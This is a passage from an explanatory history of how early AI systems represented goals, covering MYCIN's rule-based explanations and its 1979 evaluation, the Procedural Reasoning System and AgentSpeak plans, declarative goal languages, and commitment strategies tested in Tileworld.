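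The owner also probably wants light, and the switch can be on while the bulb is dead. A light sensor would measure what the owner wants more directly, although daylight could trigger it too. So a goal that is easy to measure may differ slightly from the one the owner had in mind, and people are less likely to notice the difference when the sensor works better.

"The room is tidy" is much harder. No sensor measures tidiness, so a programmer might define it as no clothes on the floor, no dishes on the desk, the books on the shelf, the chair under the desk and the bin not overflowing. People can read this list and argue with it, which is valuable. But a robot that follows it will put away a book somebody left open at the right page and ignore a heap of papers on the bed. Adding conditions helps with the cases somebody has thought of.

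The five conditions also bring in five chances of error. Suppose the robot judges each one correctly with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent, it judges all five correctly with probability

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904,

so about one inspection in ten contains a mistake. If the errors are not independent, the figure can only lie between 0.90 and 0.98. It reaches 0.98 when all five judgements fail together, for example because the camera is pointing at the wrong part of the room. Errors that come in groups thus make a completely correct inspection more likely.

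Errors with a shared cause, however, make false reports of success more likely. Suppose that two of the five conditions are false. If errors are independent, the robot must make two separate mistakes to report a tidy room, which happens less than once in 2,000 inspections. If one fault causes both mistakes, it can happen as often as once in 50. Looking again from the same position may not help, since the same fault can affect the second look.

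A programmer could instead train a neural network on photographs that people have labelled tidy or untidy, or give a picture to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and ask whether the room is tidy. Neither method needs specially painted boxes or a list of conditions. But the owner can no longer read the definition of "tidy" that the goal uses, because the standard is in the network's weights. The owner has to test the network on rooms to find where its answers differ from their own. And if the programmer uses one model to answer all five questions from one photograph, a bad angle or a misread scene can affect several answers at once, so the owner cannot rely on the figure of one false success in 2,000, which assumes independent errors.

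## MYCIN, where users could question the goal tree

Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to prescribe for blood infections. They later extended it to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor typed laboratory results and observations of the patient at a terminal. Shakey had gathered information through its sensors, but MYCIN relied on the doctor and the laboratory. If a doctor wrongly typed that a patient had never had surgery, MYCIN could not examine the patient to check.

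MYCIN was an early expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. It had about 450 rules and tables. Its goals were mostly questions to settle, such as which organism was causing an infection, whereas Shakey's goals in STRIPS were conditions to bring about, such as a blocked door.

### From a goal to a question

One of the rules that Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce has two conditions. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test for bacteria) and round, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining, which starts from the conclusion a program needs and works back to the facts that would support it. Leaving out some details, it went like this:

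1. Take a goal and collect every rule that could help settle it.
2. Check each rule's conditions in the order in which they stand. If a condition depends on something unknown, make that a new goal and return to step 1.
3. If no rule bears on a goal, ask the doctor.
4. If all of a rule's conditions hold, record its conclusion and go on to the next rule. If one fails, drop the rule.

Here is a small tree with invented rules and much simplified medicine. A "compromised host" is a patient whose defences against infection are weak.

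- **Goal: which treatment?** This requires the organism first.
  - **Goal: which organism?**
    - **Rule 1:** if it is gram-negative and rod-shaped, it is *E. coli* (0.6).
    - **Rule 2:** if the patient is a compromised host and caught the infection in hospital, it is *E. coli* (0.5).
      - **Goal: is the patient a compromised host?**
        - **Rule 3:** if the patient takes steroids, yes (1.0).

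The program begins with Rule 1. No rule can determine the stain or the shape, so the program asks the doctor about both, and the answers support *E. coli* at 0.6. Because 0.6 is not conclusive, it then tries Rule 2. The first condition of Rule 2 is unknown and becomes a goal, which leads to Rule 3 and a question about steroids. The doctor answers yes to this and to the next question, whether the infection began in hospital, so Rule 2 supports *E. coli* at 0.5.

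These numbers are certainty factors, which Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised for MYCIN. Two factors x and y in favour of the same conclusion combine as

x + y(1 − x), here 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The first rule leaves 0.4 of the doubt, and the second removes half of that. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total. If the doctor were only 0.8 certain about the steroids, Rule 2 would count for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the total would be 0.76.

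The formula treats the two rules as separate pieces of evidence, so if both rested on the same clue, the program would count it twice. In *The Certainty Factor Model*, Heckerman recalls that many AI researchers at the time doubted that proper probability calculations were practical, and certainty factors became the standard method in rule-based systems.

### Going up with WHY and down with HOW

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code of the rule behind MYCIN's current question. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Both used what the team called a history tree, which had a node for each goal and recorded which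 rules the program had tried and why any had failed.

In the small example, suppose MYCIN has just asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism. It adds that the patient is already known to be a compromised host, so if the infection also began in hospital, Rule 2 gives evidence of 0.5 for *E. coli*. The doctor types WHY again and gets the next goal up, choosing a treatment. The doctor doesn't remember entering anything about weak defences, so they type HOW and the number of the compromised-host condition. The program prints Rule 3. When the doctor types HOW again, this time about the steroids, the program prints that the doctor supplied this fact in answer to question 3.

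With WHY, the doctor could trace a question up to the goals that had prompted it, and with HOW, trace a goal down to the rules and answers that had settled it. After the consultation the doctor could also type questions in English, which the program matched against patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. It could handle questions about things that had not happened. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program names the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and on request shows that the rule required a round organism, but this one was a rod. The triangle table in STRIPS kept no such record of failures.

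These explanations were faithful to the computation because MYCIN printed the same rules it had run, with the facts that had made them succeed or fail. Editing a rule therefore changed the explanation too. But the explanation routines did not read the code of the rule interpreter, the procedure that decided which rule to try next. Programmers had written their knowledge of the interpreter into the routines. If they had later changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have printed a false account of how it worked.

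### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN's explanations would be of limited use to a doctor if its advice were bad. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared MYCIN with human prescribers on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases from hospital records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. The prescribers had to choose a treatment before anyone had identified the organism.

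MYCIN and eight people at Stanford worked from the same written summaries. The people were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The treatment that the hospital had actually given counted as a ninth human prescriber. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one prescriber was a computer. They could rate each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable here:

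| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, range | 34–50 (42.5–62.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

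MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The prescribers as a group differed by more than chance would explain (p < 0.01), but this doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. The result does support the claim that its choices were about as good as theirs on cases of this kind. Like the hospital, MYCIN missed nothing, but its choice of drugs was narrower. The hospital had given two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

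The winning score of 65% looks low partly because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones. They name the small number of cases as the main limitation, and leave open whether practising doctors would accept the program and whether it would help their patients.

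The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the evaluation did not test the explanations. In a later survey of 200 physicians by the Stanford group, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. It became clear whether MYCIN's explanations were good enough only when William Clancey, a member of the team, tried to teach medical students with them.

### What the trace left out

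Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules. He expected rules taken from experts to make sense to students, but found that they lacked much of what a student needed. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) traces the problem to two omissions.

The first was the reason a rule was true. Under one rule, MYCIN would not prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nothing in the program represented the drug's action or the teeth. A student who typed WHY would have got only the rule and the goal it served. The missing reason matters for treatment as well as teaching, because a doctor who knows about the teeth can see that a child with a life-threatening infection should perhaps have tetracycline anyway, which the rule alone does not show.

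The experts had not necessarily been careless. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or they answered slowly and tentatively. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every patient, so physicians don't need to go through them each time.

The second omission concerned the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 535 has five: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all of them hold, there is some evidence for two particular bacteria. The age condition has no medical role in this rule. It comes before the last condition so that MYCIN will not ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. Swapping the two conditions would not change the rule's conclusions about any patient, but MYCIN could then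 ask that question about a child.

A doctor who typed WHY when MYCIN asked about alcohol would see the patient's age listed among the established facts, in the same form as the bacterial meningitis. Although everything on the screen would accurately reflect the rule, the doctor could easily conclude that being over 17 was evidence for these bacteria.

The first three conditions of Rule 535 also have a hidden purpose, which is to make the program establish that the patient has meningitis, and then that it is bacterial, before considering particular bacteria. Working from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy for diagnosis, but no rule states it. Clancey found this strategy by drawing the tree of goals and noting the order in which MYCIN settled them.

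The order of the rules themselves, however, had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered them. It might ask about alcohol before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. A student watching the questions could not tell which parts of their order reflected medical thinking.

Clancey found that in rules about causes of disease, the certainty factors generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader who took 0.4 as a measure of likelihood alone would misread it. The meanings of goal names could also drift, as when "significance" came to cover both signs of infection and cultures free of contamination. This didn't harm the advice, because the rules still linked the right data to the right decisions, but it made the rules hard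 to understand and change.

### Strategy as rules of its own

Davis had already given MYCIN some meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. One meta-rule for pelvic abscesses made the program try rules mentioning one group of bacteria before rules mentioning another. The principle behind it was to consider common causes first, but the meta-rule did not include that principle, and every other disease would have needed its own version.

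In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger describe a rebuilt program that stored its strategy separately from its medical knowledge. Its meta-rules named no diseases. One made the program pursue the common causes of whatever it was considering, and a later one made it pursue the unusual causes. The medical knowledge was in a hierarchy of diseases with labels such as "cause", "subtype" and "unusual causes". If the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the bacteria under "unusual causes" and considered each in turn. It then asked whether the patient was a compromised host before asking about a low white-cell count, as a physician would probably begin with the broader question.

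NEOMYCIN could therefore explain why it asked a question by showing how the question fit its strategy. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels show in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* how to generate explanations that state a general principle a student can apply to other cases. For the question about weak defences, such an explanation might be that the program is looking for unusual causes of the meningitis.

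Clancey reports that the rewrite took many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out what the conditions in their rules were for. New experts would have to classify their own knowledge as well as state it, which he thought might take considerable help and patience. Explaining a question also took more than translating a rule into English, because the program had to relate a general meta-rule to the case at hand. MYCIN's simple format had let its authors write rules quickly when nobody knew much about building expert systems, and Clancey thinks this simplicity may be why the program succeeded.

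Some of the strategy remained implicit even in NEOMYCIN. The order of its meta-rules made it compare neighbouring diseases in the hierarchy before considering the subtypes of any one of them, but no rule stated this preference.

Separating out the strategy did not supply the medical reasons either. Clancey concluded that these had to be stored alongside the rules. He argues against writing the causal steps into the rules themselves, which would have let the program reason through them and include them in the trace, because a doctor often can't observe the steps. For instance, a doctor frequently uses the diagnosis to infer how an organism entered the body. Clancey wrote a small program that stored the reasons alongside 40 rules on bacterial meningitis. For alcoholism, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into the lungs.

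MYCIN's trace was trustworthy because it was tied to the computation, but a stored reason for a rule has no such tie. By 1993, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey had come to regard such explanations as accounts written after the fact, which help people see why someone wrote a rule but do not prove it correct. His earlier paper gives an example. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, though the sign is still useful. If MYCIN had stored the explanation as the reason for a rule, its advice would have been just as sound, and nothing in its performance would have revealed that the reason was false.

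## The Procedural Reasoning System, where goals triggered stored plans

STRIPS worked out a complete plan before Shakey moved, which suited a building where little changed during planning. In the 1980s Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, also at SRI, built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) for surroundings that change faster. PRS picked a plan from a library of procedures that people had written in advance, instead of building one by search.

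*Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes a robot intended to assist astronauts on a space station. An astronaut asks for a wrench and the robot sets off to get it. On the way it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets, treats the fault as more urgent, deals with it, and then goes back for the wrench. A planner that had to finish planning before it acted would do badly here, and so would one that could repair its plan but never change its goal. Much of the information that a plan needs also becomes available only along the way, which is why people driving to the airport don't decide at home which lane to be in at each junction.

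### Beliefs, goals and knowledge areas

PRS had a database of beliefs, which could be wrong, and a set of current goals. Its procedures were called knowledge areas, and the ones it had started but not finished were its intentions. Researchers call such programs belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The scheme draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is more than a belief combined with a desire.

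A PRS goal described behaviour over a period of time, whereas a STRIPS goal described a final state. If p is a condition, (! p) means make p true by the end, (? p) means test whether p is true at the start, and (# p) means keep p true throughout. The (# p) form could have expressed goals that Shakey's could not, such as clearing one doorway while keeping a second clear.

A knowledge area had an invocation condition and a body. The condition specified which goals or new beliefs triggered the procedure, and in what circumstances. The body was a network of subgoals that could include branches and loops. For a trip to another room, the main subgoals were to plan a path, leave the present room and follow the path. A separate knowledge area covered how to leave a room, and PRS looked it up only when it reached that step.

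Georgeff and Lansky say that a knowledge area expresses a fact about the effects of certain steps under certain conditions. In practice, this "fact" was a claim by whoever wrote the procedure, and PRS relied on it.

### One turn of the interpreter

The interpreter, the program that ran everything else, repeated a short cycle. Slightly simplified, it went like this:

1. Update the beliefs from sensors and messages.
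2. Collect the new goals and changed beliefs that might trigger a procedure.
3. Find the procedures that they trigger and whose other conditions hold.
4. Choose one.
5. Put it on an intention stack. A procedure for a subgoal goes on top of the procedure that needs it, and a procedure for an unrelated goal starts a new stack.
6. Run one step of an intention and go back to the beginning.

Because the interpreter checked for new events after every step, a warning light could interrupt a trip down the corridor. Programmers could also write metalevel knowledge areas, which were procedures for running PRS itself. These could choose which applicable procedure to use or which intention to work on next.

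PRS gave up some of the generality of STRIPS for speed. STRIPS could attempt any goal its formulas could express, and it sometimes found a plan nobody had thought of. PRS could pursue a goal only if someone had written a procedure for it, but it could start at once. A person had to read the library of procedures as well as the goal to predict its behaviour.

Georgeff and Lansky tested PRS on Flakey, a newer SRI robot. Flakey planned a path to a target room, found its way there along hallways and around corners, avoided obstacles, and stopped when its path was completely blocked. When someone typed in a simulated jet fault, it interrupted the trip and began a diagnosis based on real space shuttle procedures. Georgeff and Lansky gave no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the design worked but not how reliably.

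Georgeff continued the work at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, where dMARS, written in C++, succeeded PRS. In 1996 his colleague Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small logic-based language that captured the essentials of such systems. It was too abstract for building real applications, but the Jason interpreter later extended it into a practical language.

### A delivery robot in five lines

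Here is a program in the style of AgentSpeak for a robot that takes parcels upstairs:

```
1  lift(ok). ramp(clear).
2  +!deliver(P,R) <- fetch(P); !reach(R); release(P).
3  +!reach(R) : lift(ok) <- ride_lift; drive_to(R).
4  +!reach(R) : ramp(clear) <- climb_ramp; drive_to(R).
5  -!reach(R) : lift(ok) <- -lift(ok); !reach(R).
```

Line 1 contains the starting beliefs. The other lines are plans, each with a trigger, sometimes a context after the colon, and a body after the arrow. The trigger +!reach(R) means the agent has acquired the goal of reaching room R, and -!reach(R) means a plan for that goal has failed. Inside a body, an exclamation mark posts a subgoal, a minus sign deletes a belief, and plain names such as ride_lift are actions. The action fetch(P) searches for a parcel and picks it up.

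Suppose somebody sends the robot the goal deliver(parcel,room12) on a day when the lift is stuck.

| What happens | Intention stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| The goal arrives and triggers line 2. | line 2 |
| The robot fetches the parcel. | line 2 |
| Line 2 posts reach(room12). Lines 3 and 4 both apply, and the interpreter takes the earlier one. | line 3, line 2 |
| The lift doors stay shut, so ride_lift fails. The interpreter drops line 3, and the failure triggers line 5. | line 5, line 2 |
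| Line 5 deletes lift(ok) and posts reach(room12) again. Now only line 4 applies. | line 4, line 5, line 2 |
| The robot climbs the ramp and drives to room 12. Lines 4 and 5 are complete. | line 2 |
| The robot opens its gripper. Line 2 is complete. | empty |

The agent recovered without any search because the programmer had supplied a second route. If the ramp had failed too, no plan would have applied and the delivery would have failed.

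### When the plan ends and the parcel isn't there

Suppose the parcel slips out of the gripper on the ramp. The robot drives on to room 12 and opens its empty gripper. The action succeeds because the gripper opens, so line 2 ends and the goal disappears from the agent's memory, even though the parcel is still on the ramp.

Nothing in the program specifies that the parcel should be in room 12. The interpreter uses deliver(parcel,room12) only to find line 2, although a person would read it as describing a result. If a programmer deleted fetch(P) from that line, the robot would make the trip with an empty gripper, and the interpreter would still treat the delivery as complete because, unlike Shakey's execution monitor, it has no goal formula to test.

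Winikoff and colleagues observed in 2002 that BDI systems, including PRS, dMARS and several later platforms, generally treated goals as events that trigger plans. The theory of BDI agents required more than this. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) presents an idealised interpreter that ends each cycle by dropping goals and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible. A program whose goals are purely procedural, consisting only of plans, cannot do this.

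Goals that trigger stored plans let an agent act without lengthy deliberation in a fast-changing environment. Attaching plans to goals also helps keep the agent from adopting ones it can do nothing about, such as making the rain stop. Winikoff and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the plans and add the declarative part of a goal, the condition to be made true.

For the delivery robot, a programmer can replace line 2 with three lines and send the robot the goal in(parcel,room12):

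```
2a  +!in(P,R) : in(P,R) <- true.
2b  +!in(P,R) <- fetch(P); !reach(R); release(P); look; ?in(P,R).
2c  -!in(P,R) : not lost(P) <- !in(P,R).
```

If the agent already believes that the parcel is in the room, line 2a ends at once. Otherwise, in line 2b, the robot delivers the parcel, photographs the room, and tests whether the parcel is there. If the parcel slipped off on the ramp, the test fails, line 2c posts the goal again, and the robot goes back to look for the parcel. Without the condition "not lost(P)", the robot would search forever for a parcel that somebody had taken home. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, use patterns of AgentSpeak plans in this way to define several types of declarative goal.

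The Goal(s, P, f) construct of Winikoff and colleagues builds the test into the language. While the agent runs the plans P, the interpreter checks the success condition s and the failure condition f, and abandons the plan if either becomes true. If the plan finishes and neither is true, it runs P again. The three-line version doesn't make these checks while a plan is running. If a colleague carries the parcel to room 12 while the robot is searching downstairs, the robot keeps searching, whereas Goal(s, P, f) would stop the search as soon as the robot learned where the parcel was.

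Either way, the test checks the agent's beliefs, much as Shakey's monitor checked its stored facts. The camera step makes the condition informative. If the programmer had made release(P) add the belief in(P,R), the test would always succeed.

### GOAL and 2APL

Some languages made conditions the normal way to store a goal. According to de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002), in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, earlier agent languages had concentrated on "goals-to-do" instead of the end to be reached. Their work led to the language GOAL, in which an agent has a list of logical formulas for what it believes and another for what it wants. A formula counts as something still to achieve if

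goal(φ) and not bel(φ),

that is, if φ follows from the goals but not from the beliefs. Rules written by the programmer use this test to select actions. In the blocks world, one rule permits moving a block when the move puts it in its final position. The interpreter deletes a goal only when the agent believes that it has achieved all of it.

2APL, from Utrecht University, also stores goals as conditions and removes them once they are achieved. If a plan finishes without achieving its goal, the goal remains. Rules connect a goal and a belief with a plan, so programmers can still write ready-made procedures. Other rules replace plans that have failed.

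In such languages, it matters how the programmer divides conditions into goals. Winikoff and colleagues note that in GOAL, having the goals a and b is different from having the goal "a and b", because the agent may achieve a and b at different times. In the Sussman anomaly, for example, C starts on A, and the desired tower has A on B and B on C. If On(A,B) and On(B,C) are separate goals, the agent can put A on B and delete the first goal, then take A off again, put B on C and delete the second. It has then achieved both goals without building the tower that a person reading the two formulas would probably expect.

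Stored conditions also help a program detect conflicts between goals, but they may not be enough on their own. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of a cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table, with food both on the table and on a shelf. The cat can do both at once only if it eats the food on the table. To detect this possible conflict, the program has to look at the subgoals in the plans for each goal.

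Later languages continued to mix the two kinds of goal. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) presents a language with goals that are events, goals that are conditions, and goals for which the agent plans ahead.

### Faults in the space shuttle's thrusters

Georgeff also applied PRS to the shuttle's reaction control system, the small jets that control which way the spacecraft points. Georgeff and Ingrand's *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning* describes two copies of PRS that exchanged messages. One, called RCS, contained the malfunction procedures largely as they appeared in the shuttle's manuals. The other, INTERFACE, handled sensors, switches and valves. It could not move the switches itself, so it prompted an astronaut to move them.

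When RCS requested a closed valve, INTERFACE asked for the switch to be moved and reported success only after an indicator beside the switch showed that the valve had closed. This procedure tested its result because a programmer had written the test into its body. The indicator normally lagged the switch by about two seconds, and the mismatch triggered two further procedures that checked for a faulty valve. The one that watched for the indicator's in-between position suspended itself until the readings agreed or ten seconds had passed, so a normal delay didn't cause an alarm.

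The result PRS produced could depend on the order in which it worked on its goals, not just on the goals themselves. In one scenario, a pressure sensor jammed at 170 pounds per square inch (psi) while the paired sensor correctly read 245. The low reading set off an alarm, and RCS requested the true pressure from INTERFACE. INTERFACE now had two goals, to answer the request and to identify the faulty sensor. If it had answered first, it would have averaged the readings and reported 207. To prevent this, the programmers had marked the sensor check as a "safety handler", and a metalevel procedure put all safety handlers ahead of other work. INTERFACE discarded the bad reading and reported 245, and RCS concluded that the alarm was false.

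In another test, a pressure regulator failed and the pressure rose above 300 psi. The procedure set goals to close the valves on both helium lines. One was already closed, and PRS counted that goal as achieved without acting, so here it did treat the goal as a condition to check. It then had the backup line opened, but waited for the pressure to fall below 300 psi before having the valve handed over to the shuttle's computers, which would otherwise have shut it again.

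The researchers ran all of these tests on a simulator they had built for the purpose. Georgeff and Ingrand considered the results a severe and positive test, but wrote that critical research problems remained before PRS would be reliable enough for real space operations. They planned to test it next on the main shuttle simulators at Johnson Space Center. According to some later accounts, a version of PRS monitored the thrusters of the shuttle Discovery, which goes well beyond the tests in this paper.

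### Landing order at Sydney

OASIS, an air traffic system for Sydney airport, got closer to daily use. It advised the Flow Director, the controller who sets the landing order for arriving aircraft and tells pilots to speed up, slow down or circle. The program had one agent for each arriving aircraft, plus agents for shared tasks such as working out the landing order and estimating the wind (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992, *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System*).

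In their worked example, three aircraft of the same type must land on one runway at least three minutes apart:

| Aircraft | Landing time if left alone | Assigned time | Suggested descent speed (normally 300 knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | 320 knots |
| N | 01:02 | 01:03 | 280 knots |
| S2 | 01:03 | 01:06 | 260 knots |

The total delay is four minutes, one for N and three for S2. If S1 landed at its natural time, the others would have to land at 01:04 and 01:07, and the total would be six. An early landing counts as zero delay, so the total leaves out the cost of flying S1 faster.

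Each aircraft agent then had the goal of landing at its assigned time, which gave a definite test of success. When an aircraft passed a checkpoint, the new belief triggered a procedure that compared the actual time with the expected one and replanned if the difference was too large. In the example, N reaches a radio beacon one minute late, and its agent proposes returning to 300 knots so that it can still land at 01:03. Anyone who read the assigned time could predict the landing quite well, but not how the aircraft would get there, partly because the Flow Director chose among the proposals. For N, the other option was a path 7.5 nautical miles longer.

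Some preferences did not appear among the goals. Rao and Georgeff mention that the aircraft agents had plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories. The agents saved fuel without having a goal to do so, because the programmers had left the other trajectories out of the plan library.

In a 1992 simulation, OASIS handled realistic peak traffic of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995 it was receiving live radar data at Sydney in what Rao and Georgeff call parallel evaluation trials, with up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. NYU Stern's *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes it as a prototype. The trials are good evidence that BDI agents could keep up with real traffic, but they don't show that OASIS was used in routine service.

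Rao and Georgeff also report that in a different project, an air combat simulator, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day when plans replaced the FORTRAN rules that had modelled the pilots' reasoning. The figure comes from the simulator's builders, and it measures how quickly people could edit the plans, not how often the edits had the intended effect.

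### Explaining an action from the stack

Georgeff and Ingrand wanted a spacecraft system to explain its proposed actions in terms familiar to astronauts, and to display the procedures it was about to run. BDI agents have the data to do this. While the delivery robot is on the ramp, its intention stack contains the plan for reaching room 12 on top of the plan for delivering the parcel. A program could turn that into "I am climbing the ramp to reach room 12, and I am going to room 12 to deliver the parcel." The plans' contexts explain why the robot took the ramp, since line 3 did not apply once the agent had deleted its belief that the lift worked. Typing WHY repeatedly in MYCIN produced similar explanations, but of the program's questions rather than its actions.

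Such an explanation reflects the agent's beliefs, even when they are false. Line 5 deletes lift(ok) whenever the first route fails. If a chair had blocked the corridor upstairs while the lift was working, the robot would still have deleted lift(ok), and a technician relying on its explanation would have gone to repair a working lift. The stack is also empty after the delivery, so the robot needs a log to explain past actions.

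Some actions did not come from a goal on the stack. Flakey's procedures for avoiding obstacles responded directly to new beliefs, such as the belief that something was in the way. Georgeff and Lansky write that the underlying goal, to "avoid obstacles" or "remain safe", was implicit in these procedures. If asked why it swerved, the robot could have reported the obstacle and the procedure, but not the goal of staying safe, which only its programmers had in mind.

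## Tileworld, where commitment to a goal was measured

PRS checked for new events after every step. Noticing an event takes little time, but working out whether it should change the plan can take a lot. An agent that worked this out for every event might never finish a task.

Bratman, the philosopher behind the BDI scheme, saw intentions as part of the remedy. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats them as elements of partial plans. Someone who has decided to fly to Sydney on Friday still has to work out how to get to the airport. But if a friend suggests dinner at home that evening, they don't weigh it against the trip, because the plan has already ruled dinner out.

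*Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this into a design for agents with limited computing time. A major role of plans in this design is to limit how much further reasoning the agent must do. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan before the agent spends time comparing them. An override lets an option through if it looks important enough at first glance. On the space station, a jet fault should trigger the override, but a request to tidy a locker should not. The filter will sometimes discard an option better than the plan, which the designer accepts to save time. The designer also has to decide how firmly the agent should hold to its intentions.

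### When an agent may give up

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies. Here they are for a robot that intends to get a parcel to room 12:

| Commitment | The robot keeps the intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that the parcel is in room 12 |
| Single-minded | it believes that, or no longer believes that it can get the parcel there |
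| Open-minded | it believes that, or no longer has the goal of getting the parcel there |

If somebody has taken the parcel home, the blindly committed robot keeps looking for it. The single-minded robot stops once it no longer believes the delivery is possible. If the office manager deletes the goal because painters are working in room 12, only the open-minded robot stops. It would also stop looking for the missing parcel, because Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe its goals are achievable.

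Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. The proof relies on another axiom, that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually come to believe this. As Rao and Georgeff point out, the result is the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. To prove that the agent actually succeeds, they have to assume that its beliefs are true, which they admit is often difficult for real agents. Shakey's execution monitor depended on the same assumption.

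Their logic also allows an agent to intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain it expects. This matches how people talk about intentions, but it means a list of an agent's intentions may leave out side effects the agent foresees. A reader would have to look for those among the agent's beliefs.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built intentions out of beliefs and goals instead of treating them as a separate ingredient. Their main building block is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give this version, in slightly different notation:

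PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

Here ◇p means that p is true now or at some later point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. Agent x believes that p is false and wants it to become true. It must go on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. The condition q is a reason for having the goal, and the commitment is relativised to that reason. Levesque and colleagues call a commitment without q fanatical, because the agent can drop the goal only if it believes that p is true or will never be true.

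### Holes that appear and vanish

These definitions specify when an agent may give up a goal, but not how often it should stop to check. That depends on how long the check takes and how quickly the world changes, so researchers turned to experiments.

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes and avoids obstacles on a grid where objects appear and disappear. The experimenter can set how fast objects come and go and which rule the robot uses to decide when to think. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best rule to depend on the robot's surroundings.

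Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game by removing the tiles, so their agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score, and varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent. Bold agents carried out their whole plan before making another, cautious agents replanned after every step, and a middle group replanned after four steps. Making a plan took between 0.5 and 4 units of time.

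A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a hole is six steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and nothing changes on the way:

| Agent | Plans made | Total time if a plan takes 0.5 | Total time if a plan takes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Replans after four steps | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Bold | 1 | 6.5 | 10 |

When planning is slow, the bold agent reaches the hole just as the cautious one completes its second step. But if the hole vanishes after the bold agent has taken two steps, the agent still walks four more to an empty square.

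Bold agents did better when planning was slow, while cautious agents gained ground as the world changed faster and planning took less time. The most useful result came from a bold agent that also replanned whenever its target disappeared. It did better than the more cautious agents throughout, because it avoided nearly as much planning as a purely bold agent but still responded to the one event that made its plan worthless.

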